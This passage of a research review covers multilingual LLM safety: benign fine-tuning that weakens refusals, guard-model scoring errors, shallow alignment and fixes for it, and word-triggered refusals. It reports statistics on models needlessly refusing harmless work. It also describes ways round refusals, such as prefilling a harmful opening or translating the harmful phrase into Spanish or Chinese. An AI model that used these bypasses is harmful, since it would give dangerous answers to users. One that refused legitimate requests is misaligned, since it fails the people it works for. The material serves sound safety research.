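The guard's results on harmless requests suggest the same problem. After fine-tuning, it flagged 5.5 points more of the Korean answers. If that whole increase were a reaction to the model's new way of answering, subtracting it would reduce the Korean increase on harmful requests from 12.7 to 7.2 points. The same correction would eliminate the increase in Chinese. This correction is rough because a model that refuses less also answers more of the harmless requests, and nobody read those answers. But flags on harmless requests rose by similar amounts in Korean and English, so the guard's reaction to the new way of answering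 does not explain why Korean did so much worse than English on harmful requests.

The results for a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, are less certain. The rate at which the guard flagged answers rose from 19.2% to 40.3% in Korean and stayed flat in English. Two readers found no clear increase in Korean, but two others found one. The guard's flag rate on harmless Korean answers also rose, by 13.1 percentage points. The team calls the damage to Granite "likely but not established".

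A change in style can mislead an automatic judge. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, people reviewed 500 answers and found that the judge had wrongly flagged 43 safe ones and missed only three unsafe ones. All 43 began with a refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of answers could also make a judge miss more harmful ones, raising the share missed by up to 24 percentage points.

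*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that a guard model that does well on one model's answers may do worse on another's. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), Qwen Guard's labels matched people's on all 50 Korean answers but on only 70% of the Swahili ones. In *Lost in Refusal*, Qwen3Guard's labels matched the researchers' on 24 of 30 Korean answers, while those of three other judges matched on 18 to 22. Judging answers also seems harder than judging requests. In *BabelSafe* (2026), individual annotators agreed with a language model's safety labels 88.1% of the time for simple requests and 72.6% for answers.

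If a guard makes the same errors before and after fine-tuning, they largely cancel out in the comparison, but they don't if fine-tuning changes how the model writes. The increases that studies report after harmless fine-tuning may therefore be too large. Studies that train models to refuse could have the opposite problem, because a guard may overrate responses that contain familiar refusal phrases. The drop that Krasnodębska and colleagues measured after English-only training is too large for guard errors alone to explain, but they might explain a difference of three or four points between two data mixes.

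A "safe" label can also hide a failure to understand the request. *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a Cohere Labs volunteer project, tested the original Tiny Aya Global with harmful requests that mixed two languages. A simple safe-or-unsafe score would have rated 96% of the answers safe, but only 66% were real refusals. In most of the rest, the model misunderstood the request, for instance by treating it as a translation task.

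### Restoring refusals and the cost

Nikkumbh and colleagues tried two ways to protect refusals during fine-tuning. Both used 47 examples of the original model refusing harmful requests in English, Korean or Chinese. One, SafeGrad, removes the part of each training update that would make those refusals less likely. The other, mixing, is simpler and adds one or five copies of the examples to the training data. The table shows percentages averaged over the two runs that the team used to compare the methods.

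| Training | Flagged, harmful Korean requests | Harmless English requests refused | Harmless Korean requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2 | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| Harmless data only | 17.2 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| With SafeGrad | 8.9 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| With refusals mixed in once | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.4 |
| With five copies mixed in | 6.2 | 15.0 | 10.6 |

Five copies brought the Korean rate almost back to its original level but raised refusals of harmless English requests from 9.6% to 15.0%. One copy raised those refusals nearly as much and gave less protection. SafeGrad left more harmful answers but kept over-refusal close to its original level. The 47 refusals answer MultiJail requests that the team kept out of the test, so both methods may look better on MultiJail than they would elsewhere, though both also reduced flagged Korean answers on the XSTest requests. No one read the repaired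 models' answers, however, and the guard may be more likely to pass standard refusals, which could favour mixing.

Developers can also filter the fine-tuning data. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, score each example for risk by whether the model's internal states on it more closely resemble those for safe or unsafe answers. Four models fine-tuned on the 20% of examples with the lowest risk scores gave about 60% fewer harmful answers than when fine-tuned on a random selection, though a guard model judged which answers were harmful.

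### Nine training languages and six models

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) covered more models and languages. They wrote 1,000 harmless English examples with the help of a language model, translated them into eight languages, and fine-tuned six small models on one language at a time. Counting repeated runs and variants, they compared 357 models. They tested each on 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language of its training data. The table shows compliance rates in percent for the three smallest models.

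| Model | English test: before | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data | Portuguese test: before | After Portuguese data | Hindi test: before | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 | 17.7 | 60.3 | 16.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5 | 38.4 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 13.2 | 25.8 | 23.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 36.5 | 65.7 | 43.0 | 42.3 | 4.8 |

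English was not better protected in these models. Fine-tuning on Hindi data raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests by 47 points in English and 25 in Hindi. In Llama, the same data raised compliance in English but lowered it in Hindi. Qwen complied less often after every kind of fine-tuning shown, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so it had probably lost ability rather than become safer.

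The larger Gemma-3-4B behaved more as the brittleness explanation predicts. Training in English hardly changed its compliance in English, and training in other languages generally lowered its English compliance. But compliance often rose sharply in the training language, and in Portuguese it quadrupled. Llama-3.2-3B did not follow this pattern. Its English compliance rose after training in any of the nine languages, but its compliance in the training language rose for only four of them.

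Languages with fewer resources did not consistently lose more safety. In Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, compliance with harmful requests rose more in languages with more resources, with rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84. The other four models showed no significant relationship. A model with weak Irish may be unable to give a usable harmful answer, which would make Irish look safer. The Irish training data were also poor, with 17% of the sampled translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in the other languages.

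Automatic scoring adds more uncertainty. Hawkins and colleagues translated the answers back into English for a judge model to score. In their checks, 99% of the Hindi translations kept their meaning, but only 74% of the Irish and Tagalog ones did. The measured loss of safety also varies, often substantially, with the base model, the dataset and the length of training, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025).

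### Learning a new language

Some fine-tuning is meant to teach a model a new language. In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) used only harmless data to teach a Llama 3 model Newari, a language of Nepal, and two invented languages. All five versions of the model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests more often in the new language (44% to 67% of requests) than in English (28% to 44%).

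This suggests that a model can learn to answer in a language without learning to refuse in it equally well. It does not show how much safety the model lost in English, because the paper's main comparison has no results for the original model. The judge also had to read translated or decoded answers in the new languages. Lemofouet and colleagues warn that projects adapting models to African languages could have this problem, and note that researchers have rarely evaluated it.

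### Why some languages lose more

Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* that deliberately harmful training in one language also weakens refusals in others. The Korean and Swahili results for Tiny Aya after training on harmless data show that developers also need to test safety in languages they did not train on.

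Korean has far more text and better tools than Swahili, yet its measured increase in harmful answers was much larger, so the amount of text available in a language does not explain which languages lose the most safety. Part of the difference may arise because the guard model works poorly in Swahili. It may also arise because models handle safety partly in different layers for different languages. Li, Song and colleagues found one layer in Llama-3.1-8B that affected safety in many languages, and others that mattered mainly for Japanese and Korean. Fine-tuning that disturbed the Japanese and Korean layers could weaken safety more in Korean than in Swahili, though no one has tested this in Tiny Aya.

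The Tiny Aya results are consistent with refusals being more robust in English, but the results for the small Gemma and Llama models show that this is not a general rule. All these experiments started from models whose developers had already safety-trained them, so the researchers could not vary the language of that training. A more direct test would train copies of one pretrained model on the same refusals in different languages, then fine-tune every copy on the same harmless data. If the English-trained copy lost its Korean refusals first and the Korean-trained copy lost its English refusals first, the language of the safety data would be the likely cause.

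## Whether refusal lies only in the first words of the answer

Fine-tuning on 600 harmless English examples was enough to weaken Tiny Aya's refusals in Korean. One explanation for why so little training can disturb refusals is shallow alignment, meaning that safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer. If so, English safety data might mainly teach a model to begin with words like "I'm sorry", which would help little when it answers in Thai.

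### How an opening becomes a refusal

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer *y* with *n* tokens to a request *x* is therefore a product:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every later token depends on the first few, so a change to the opening can change the whole answer. Suppose a model opens with "I'm sorry" 5% of the time and with "Sure" 95% of the time. It goes on to refuse 98% of the time after "I'm sorry" and 2% of the time after "Sure", so it refuses about 7% of requests overall. If training raises the share of "I'm sorry" to 95% without changing how the model continues after either opening, the model refuses about 93%.

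Safety-trained models open their refusals in very uniform ways. According to *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and testing chat systems, Llama 3 8B gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its answer to a harmful request. For harmless requests, the most likely first token is "Here", at 0.26. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined Llama 2 7B's refusals to 50 harmful requests. All began with "I", and 96% with "I cannot fulfill".

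### The evidence for shallow alignment

The idea comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They first took pretrained models without safety training, supplied the opening words of a refusal and let them continue. The table shows the percentage of 330 harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B, pretrained | Gemma 7B, pretrained |
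|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

When their answers began with the longest refusal opening, the pretrained models gave almost as few harmful answers as the safety-trained versions. Text that begins by declining a request seldom goes on to fulfil it, and a model can learn this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore reduce harmful answers just by making a refusal opening more likely.

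To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained (aligned) model with its pretrained (base) version at every position in a harmful answer. They took the same 330 requests, paired each with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused, and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions for token *k*:

D(k) = Σᵥ π_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) · log[ π_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) / π_base(v | x, y₍<k₎) ]

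Here *v* runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, and y₍<k₎ is the part of the harmful answer before position *k*. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the aligned model assigns a probability of 95% to a refusal token and 5% to a compliant one, while the base model assigns them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 2.0.

For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts the next token almost as the base model would. Consistent with this, the aligned models often continued a harmful answer when the researchers supplied the start of it.

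This pattern also appears outside safety training. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found it after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the divergence peaked at the first two tokens and then stayed small. The chat models that Qi and colleagues compared with their base versions had been trained for more than safety, so the high divergence at the start could partly reflect a new style of answering rather than a new tendency to refuse.

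### Why training concentrates on the opening, and a remedy

Qi and colleagues trace the shortcut to the training examples. People who write refusals put the refusal first, and they don't naturally write answers that start listing bomb-making steps and then decline. In RLHF, the model is trained on its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning, so training rarely penalises continuing one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that, under certain conditions, both supervised fine-tuning and DPO mainly change the early tokens because the updates for later positions stay small.

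The proposed remedy is to train on answers that go wrong and then recover. Each recovery example has a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. The model sees the request and the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer, and training lowers

loss = −log π(r | x, h₍≤k₎)

so that the refusal becomes likely even at that point. In half the cases *k* was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 256 such examples, together with ordinary instructions and the model's own earlier answers to them. The divergence from the base model rose at later positions, and the model became much more robust in tests that supplied a harmful beginning. In a test of general helpfulness, its win rate against a reference model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

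The same team found that fine-tuning on harmful examples also changes the model's predictions most for the first tokens. They tried a training loss that keeps predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and barely constrains the rest. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless conversation summaries raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the constraint, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. Gemma barely changed either way. Applying the constraint to Tiny Aya would test whether its Korean refusals weakened because their openings became less likely.

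### Training that reaches further into the answer

Safety training can be made deeper. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained abliterated versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B with DPO, introducing the examples from easy to hard. An example counted as easy if the model's own answer resembled the safe answer more than the unsafe one. Training ran in three stages, and after each stage the partly trained model became the new reference against which DPO measured change.

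To measure depth, the researchers calculated how much training suppressed each token *t* of 200 unsafe answers:

suppression(t) = log π_before(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) − log π_after(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

At token positions 20 to 100, the log-probability of unsafe tokens fell by an average of 3.3 across the three models after ordinary DPO and 9.0 after the staged method. If the logarithms are natural, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely after ordinary DPO and about 8,000 times less likely after the staged method. Even ordinary DPO had an effect well beyond the opening, so shallowness is a matter of degree. The share of harmful answers on three tests was 23.5% with ordinary DPO and 9.9% with the staged method.

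DPO can lower the probability of the safe answer as well as the unsafe one, so suppressing unsafe text does not by itself show better judgement. Comparing how much the training suppressed each would help. But the models kept most of their general ability and hardly ever refused the harmless XSTest requests, so they had not simply become reluctant to write anything.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the model assesses the request before committing to a decision. The trained and untrained versions of the model diverged throughout the assessment, and most strongly near the decision, so refusal in this kind of model does not happen in the first words of the output.

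A model may also detect harm long after it has stopped refusing. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful answers of increasing length and found that ordinary refusals soon almost disappeared. A model with recovery training kept refusing for longer, but after 500 tokens it refused only about 40% of the time, which suggests that such training lets a model refuse later in an answer, but only up to a point.

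The researchers then reinserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the model's internal state there. A simple classifier separated harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy, much better than one that read the state at the last written token. The separation was poor at the start of the answer and improved as the answer grew. Reinserting the marker alone also made many models refuse. Refusal thus seems tied to the start of a turn, while the information needed to refuse remains available throughout. However, the classifier learned from labelled examples, so the model itself may not use the signal the classifier found.

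### An opening that ignores the request

The shortcut explains how a model can refuse, but not how it tells which requests to refuse. Wang, Dravid and colleagues tested this with the pretrained version of Olmo-3-7B on the 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests of XSTest. When the model wrote the whole answer itself, it refused 56.3% of the unsafe requests and 5.5% of the safe ones. It could refuse before any safety fine-tuning, presumably because its training text already contains many refusals. When the researchers began its answer with "I'm sorry", the model refused nearly all the unsafe requests, but also roughly nine in ten of the safe ones, including a question about how to stop a Python program.

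Qi and colleagues made pretrained models look safe by supplying the first words of a refusal, but all 330 of their test requests were harmful. The Olmo evidence suggests that a pretrained model given such an opening would also have refused most harmless requests. For a model to be useful, safety training must at least teach it which requests to answer with "I'm sorry".

Olmo did much better when its answer began with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", refusing 81.9% of unsafe requests and only 4.2% of safe ones. When "Okay" came directly after a space instead, Olmo gave harmful answers to 42.5% of the unsafe requests. The version with the full stop and blank line led the model to reason about the request, as in many of the reasoning examples in its training data. But the same opening made two pretrained Qwen3 models refuse less often.

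Wang, Dravid and colleagues also created such an effect by editing training data. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout one stage of Olmo's training, and the model then solved 37.2% of a set of mathematics problems when its answers opened with "Chicken", instead of 2.4%. The effect of an opening depends on what followed it in training, not on its meaning. An apology in Yoruba might therefore do little to produce a refusal if refusals rarely followed such apologies in the training data.

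Even in English, an answer that begins like a refusal doesn't always become one. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) changed models' internal states so that their answers always began like refusals. In Qwen3-1.7B, only about a third of these openings became complete refusals, and the rest turned back into ordinary answers. Gemma 2 2B completed 87% of the refusals after a strong change but only 30% to 40% after a weaker one. The models were refusing to guess at unknown facts, not refusing harmful requests, and changing the internal state may affect more than the opening.

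### From English openings to other languages

The argument for a language gap is that safety training mostly raises the probability of the tokens that open a refusal. Most refusals in the data are in English, so these are English tokens, such as "I". A model normally answers a Thai request in Thai, so it has to begin with different tokens. If training never raised the probability of Thai refusal openings, the model begins as it would have before safety training and goes on to comply.

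Wang and colleagues, whose survey of 14 languages found very weak refusals in Yoruba, also listed the tokens that most distinctively open each model's refusals:

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | I, It | Ich | 我, 很 | ฉัน | Mi, Emi |
| Qwen2.5-7B | I, As | Es, Ich | 我 | ขอ, ฉ | Mo |
| Llama-3.1-8B | I | Ich | 我 | ฉ | I |

All three models have their own refusal openings in German, Chinese and Thai, often a word for "I" or the start of one. These models did learn to begin refusals in other languages, so the argument fails in its simplest form. But they may have learned this from safety data in those languages, since Meta's data for Llama 3.1 included Thai.

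Yoruba fits the argument better. Llama opens its Yoruba refusals with what looks like the English "I", and it complied with harmful Yoruba requests more often than Qwen or Gemma, which open theirs in Yoruba. But this comparison covers only one language and three models, and the "I" could also be the start of a Yoruba word. A model with poor Yoruba would also lack both the Yoruba opening and the ability to recognise a harmful request, so the missing opening may not be why it complies.

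The same number of tokens also covers more text in some languages than in others. In Llama and Qwen, the first token of ฉัน, the Thai word for "I", is only its first letter. Five tokens are enough for most of "I cannot fulfill your request" in English but may cover only a word or two in Thai. Training that changes only the first five positions could then determine an entire English refusal but leave most of a Thai one to what the model learned in pretraining.

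The argument's weakest step is its assumption that a model will begin its answer to a Thai request in Thai. GPT-OSS-20B refuses requests in almost any language with the same English sentence, and the 8B model of Krasnodębska and colleagues replied less often in the user's language after English-only safety training. Evidently, a harmful request in another language can trigger an English opening. The danger would then be greatest in models that consistently answer in the user's language.

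GPT-OSS is an imperfect test of whether refusal lies only in the first words of the answer, because it reasons before it answers. The reasoning may already have determined the refusal, in which case the stock sentence is only a result of it. The 8B model does not reason first, but some of its answers in a language other than the user's may not have been refusals in English.

If refusal depended mainly on English openings, asking a model to write in English should make it refuse more. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports an experiment in which models translated and summarised the same court material into different languages. The output language strongly affected how often they refused, as it should if refusal depends on the answer's first words, but English did not consistently raise refusals. GPT-OSS refused least when writing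 in English and most in Italian, while Llama refused most in French. Both models also refused more when the instruction was in the language of the source text instead of the target language. These were needless refusals of legitimate work, so refusals of harmful requests might follow another pattern.

A comparison of whole answers also gives the simple argument little support. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares refusals by aligned and unaligned versions of four models. On XSTest requests, alignment raised the refusal rate by about 6 percentage points in English, about 7 in Thai, and between 4 and 8 in the other languages. The effect of the developers' training, whatever data they used, was therefore not confined to English openings.

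Some defences that act on the opening of an answer depend on the language by design. The method of Gu and colleagues collects a model's refusals, counts their first tokens and makes every answer begin with one of those tokens. For Llama 2 that token would be "I", whatever language the user writes in. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) uses a list of refusal openings drawn up for English tests and suggests extracting new lists from refusals in other languages.

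### How to measure depth in several languages

No published study appears to have measured, position by position, how far safety training changes a model in several languages. The link from shallow alignment to the language gap is therefore an inference. Wang and colleagues came closest, with a score for the first token alone:

refusal score = log Σ_R p(t) − log Σ_other p(t)

The first sum covers the tokens that open the model's refusals in the language of the request, and the second covers all other tokens. The score is zero when the two groups are equally likely. It does not measure later positions or compare the model with its version before safety training.

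A direct test would start with a pretrained model that already follows ordinary instructions in both English and Thai. Researchers would train one copy on refusals and harmless examples in English, and a second copy on the same examples in Thai. They would then measure how far each copy's predictions diverge from the starting model's at each position in matching harmful answers in the two languages, preferably written by native speakers. Repeating the measurement on harmless answers would show how much of the change was unrelated to refusal. They should measure position in words or as a share of the answer, because Thai text may take more tokens.

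The researchers could then supply a refusal opening in Thai and see whether the English-trained copy completes it. The possible causes of weak Thai refusals predict different results:

| What English training did | Change at the start of English answers | Change at the start of Thai answers | After a supplied Thai opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised only English openings | large | small | completes the refusal |
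| Raised only English openings, in a model that has seen few Thai refusals | large | small | often turns back to answering |
| Raised openings in both languages, but only slightly in Thai | large | moderate | completes the refusal |

English and Thai refusal openings should be scored separately at the first token of the answer to a Thai request. If training raised only the English score, the model would refuse in English, and the gap would appear once a developer trained it to reply in Thai. The test that supplies the opening of the answer should also include harmless Thai requests, because Olmo completed the refusal after "I'm sorry" whether or not the request was harmful.

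## Whether models refuse words or meanings

Safety training could also tie refusal to particular English words. If a model learns to refuse requests because they contain words such as "bomb" or "kill", it may answer a harmful request when translation removes those words. It would also refuse harmless English requests that contain them.

### Dangerous words in harmless questions

Several of the studies above used *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test of needless refusals. It contrasts harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), with harmful ones that differ in only a few words, such as how to kill a person.

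In the 2023 tests, Meta's Llama 2 70B refused harmless questions more often than any other model. With Meta's standing instructions, it fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. Without those instructions, the rates were 14% and 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the harmless questions, and it still refused all but one of the harmful ones.

Röttger and his team attributed the needless refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to certain words or phrases instead of the meaning of the whole request. They suspected that "killing" had appeared mostly in dangerous requests in Llama 2's safety data, but they could not check because Meta had not published the data.

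Some of Llama 2's answers do not fit this explanation well. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it declined to explain how to harm anyone, "whether in a video game or in real life". The refusal mentions video games, so the model had not simply misinterpreted the word "kill".

Lexical overfitting also need not be overfitting to English. A model may represent the English "kill" and the Spanish "matar" in nearly the same way, and a refusal learned from one word would then carry over to the other. Spanish-speaking programmers also "kill" processes, so the Python example can separate three possible rules:

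| What the model reacts to | Kill a Python process, in English | Kill a Python process, in Spanish | Kill a person, in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The English word "kill" | refuses | answers | answers |
| The idea of killing, in any language | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| The meaning of the whole request | answers | answers | refuses |

Only the first rule depends on English. A model that follows it should refuse more harmless requests in English and answer more harmful ones in other languages. But translation alone can also produce the extra refusals in English. If the translator replaces "kill" with "stop", even a model that reacts to the idea of killing will answer the translated request.

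### Harmless parts of harmful requests

Harmful training requests also contain harmless material, and a model may learn to refuse that too. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) extracted this harmless material from their safety training data. They had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful request, then rewrite the request to keep only the harmless content. For example, a request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for ways to access the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally and securely. They sent each rewritten request back to GPT-4o and repeated the extraction if GPT-4o refused it.

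They then trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which refused few requests of any kind, to minimise this loss:

loss = α · Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(harmless request, answer)

Here ℓ is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the desired response, and α is the weight on refusals. With α = 1, the model learns only from refusals. With α = 0.2, ordinary answers to harmless requests have the remaining weight of 0.8.

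The table shows what percentage of the extracted requests the model refused, and the same for three sets of rewordings, each further from the extracted requests than the last. All of these requests are harmless.

| Harmless request | Before training | Refusals only (α = 1) | With harmless data (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As extracted | 3.63 | 100.00 | 71.37 |
| Same content in other words | 3.23 | 100.00 | 70.56 |
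| One detail may be missing | 3.21 | 99.60 | 64.26 |
| Any details may be missing | 2.01 | 96.39 | 45.38 |

Including ordinary harmless data reduced the problem, but much of it remained. Rewording a request made almost no difference as long as its content stayed the same, and refusals fell clearly only when details disappeared. The model seems to have reacted more to the requests' subject matter than to their exact wording, so the refusals could persist in translation. But the rewordings often kept key nouns, such as "filing cabinet", so they do not fully separate the effect of words from that of content.

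Llama 2 showed the same pattern after training on responses that begin by complying and then refuse, which Qi and colleagues proposed as a remedy for shallow alignment. Its refusal rate on the extracted requests rose from 22.18% to 66.94%, but after training it refused only 31.73% of the most distant rewordings. Teaching a model to refuse later in a response evidently does not stop it from refusing the wrong requests.

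Some of these refusals may reflect a general reluctance to answer rather than a response to particular triggers. When the harmless data came from Alpaca, a general set of about 22,000 instructions, the Llama 3 model also refused 95.75% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, which are unrelated to burglary. The effect was narrower with reinforcement learning, where the model refused none of the maths problems but 98.48% of a set of harmless requests from OR-Bench that sound dangerous.

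Xue and colleagues then replaced Alpaca with 248 of the extracted requests, each paired with a helpful answer. The next table compares the results of supervised fine-tuning with each kind of harmless data. Koala contains ordinary user requests, and SorryBench contains harmful ones. Rates are in percent.

| Model | Harmless data | Koala: refused | OR-Bench: refused | SorryBench: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
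| Llama 3 | Before training | 5.00 | 16.83 | 85.71 |
| Llama 3 | Alpaca | 57.22 | 99.85 | 1.36 |
| Llama 3 | Matched requests | 21.11 | 59.21 | 7.95 |
| Qwen2.5 | Before training | 3.33 | 10.39 | 90.67 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alpaca | 43.33 | 99.55 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 | Matched requests | 15.00 | 51.55 | 4.85 |

With about a hundredth of the harmless data, the models refused far fewer harmless requests, and attacks succeeded slightly more often. The researchers write that their method makes needless refusals less frequent than they were before training, but in these results the rates are still well above those before training. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a useless answer to a harmful request counted as a successful attack if it had no such phrase.

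The close match between harmful and harmless requests mattered. When the team trained on the most distant rewordings instead, the Llama 3 model refused 60.34% of the Koala requests, about as many as with Alpaca. All of this training was in English, but the result suggests that the harmless Latvian requests in a data mix should cover the same subjects as the harmful ones, as they do in the paired templates of Neuwinger and colleagues.

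### Adding or replacing one word

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added one unrelated word for something harmful to each of 130 harmful requests that eight open models had all answered at least some of the time. When the word came at the end, refusals rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. The largest increase was in Qwen3.5-27B, which had refused the original requests 22% of the time.

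Models could often identify the word that did not belong. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked Qwen3.5-4B to name the word that someone had inserted by accident. On requests where it could do this reliably, adding a word at the end still raised the refusal rate by 33 points.

In another test, the researchers added one of ten especially powerful words to harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. This raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than adding a neutral word did. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. It may therefore have been refusing what it took the altered request to mean, rather than reacting blindly to the word.

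Replacing a word that already has a role in the request is a better test. The researchers took harmless OR-Bench requests that the models had refused and replaced one influential word in each with a synonym that had no harmful association. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed refusals by at most 2 points.

A synonym can also change what a request means. Two other language models checked whether each new version still asked for the same thing. One accepted 61% of the versions and the other 79%. Among the versions that both accepted, refusals fell by 2 to 16 points. Wording therefore affects refusals even when the meaning stays the same, but some of the original drop probably came from changes in meaning.

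Context also affects refusal. "Kill" was the most influential word in both harmless and harmful XSTest questions, yet a measure of the models' internal tendency to refuse was higher for a randomly chosen harmful question than for a randomly chosen harmless one at least 94% of the time. In the refusal score from the earlier examples, a dangerous word adds points, but the rest of the request also affects the total.

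These experiments used only English, and they do not show that safety training created the sensitivity to words. The researchers suggest measuring each word's effect separately in every language a model can use. If "matar" increased refusals of Spanish requests as much as "kill" increases refusals of English ones, the model would be responding to the word's meaning rather than its English form.

### Translating one part of a request

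Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, came closer to such a test by translating only part of each request. They split each of 190 harmful requests into a request phrase, such as "Write a script", and a harmful phrase, such as "exploit vulnerabilities", then translated one of the two into Spanish or Chinese. If refusals depend on harmful English words, translating the harmful phrase should reduce refusals more than translating the request phrase.

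One column of the table shows the percentage of fully English requests that each model refused. The other columns show how many percentage points lower the refusal rate was when the harmful phrase was translated instead of the request phrase.

| Model | Refused in English | Difference in Spanish | Difference in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek | 97.4 | 5.3 | −0.5 |
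| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 2.6 |

The original plan covered Gemini and DeepSeek. Three of their four differences are about 5 points in the predicted direction, but none is statistically significant after the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study makes many comparisons. Mistral's difference in Spanish is significant after the correction, with a 95% interval of 8.4 to 18.9 points, and it was 12.1 points with a second judge model. But the team added Mistral and GPT-5.4-mini only after seeing the first results, and calls this part of the study exploratory. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of requests in every combination of languages, which leaves little room for a difference.

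Mistral's results for Spanish follow the same pattern. It gave harmful answers to 11.1% of the fully English requests, 11.6% of those with a Spanish request phrase and 22.6% of those with a Spanish harmful phrase. Reliance on English words would produce this pattern. Translating either phrase into Chinese, though, raised the rate by about the same amount, to 18.9% for the request phrase and 19.5% for the harmful phrase.

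Phrase length may explain part of the differences. The harmful phrase was usually longer, averaging 14.3 characters in Chinese compared with 6.1 for the request phrase, so translating it changed more of the text. Misunderstanding seems a less likely cause, at least for Gemini. When Zhou and colleagues kept only requests whose content Gemini could restate correctly, the differences were 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese. They also tried 50 harmless XSTest questions and found no clear difference in any model, but a test that small could easily miss one.

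Most refusals did not require the harmful words to be in English. Mistral, the least cautious of the four models, still refused at least 73.7% of requests in every combination, including those with both phrases translated. This is probably because models represent harmful content similarly across languages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose middle layers represent harm in English and in Indian languages along closely matching directions, with a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical.

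Spanish and Chinese are both high-resource languages, so word meanings may carry over less well in lower-resource languages. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 18 languages, including Yoruba and Guaraní. It paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same structure and translated only the words that differed. The models tended to refuse less often in languages with fewer resources, but refusals declined much less steeply than when the whole request was translated.

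This is consistent with refusals depending partly on harmful English words, but Ifebi and colleagues did not run the reverse test of translating the shared words and leaving the harmful ones in English. Mixing languages might itself weaken refusals, and they suggest that it disrupts how the model identifies the language of a request. They also counted every answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack, so a model that did not understand a Guaraní phrase and responded only to the harmless English around it would count as unsafe.

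### Needless refusals in English and missed harm elsewhere

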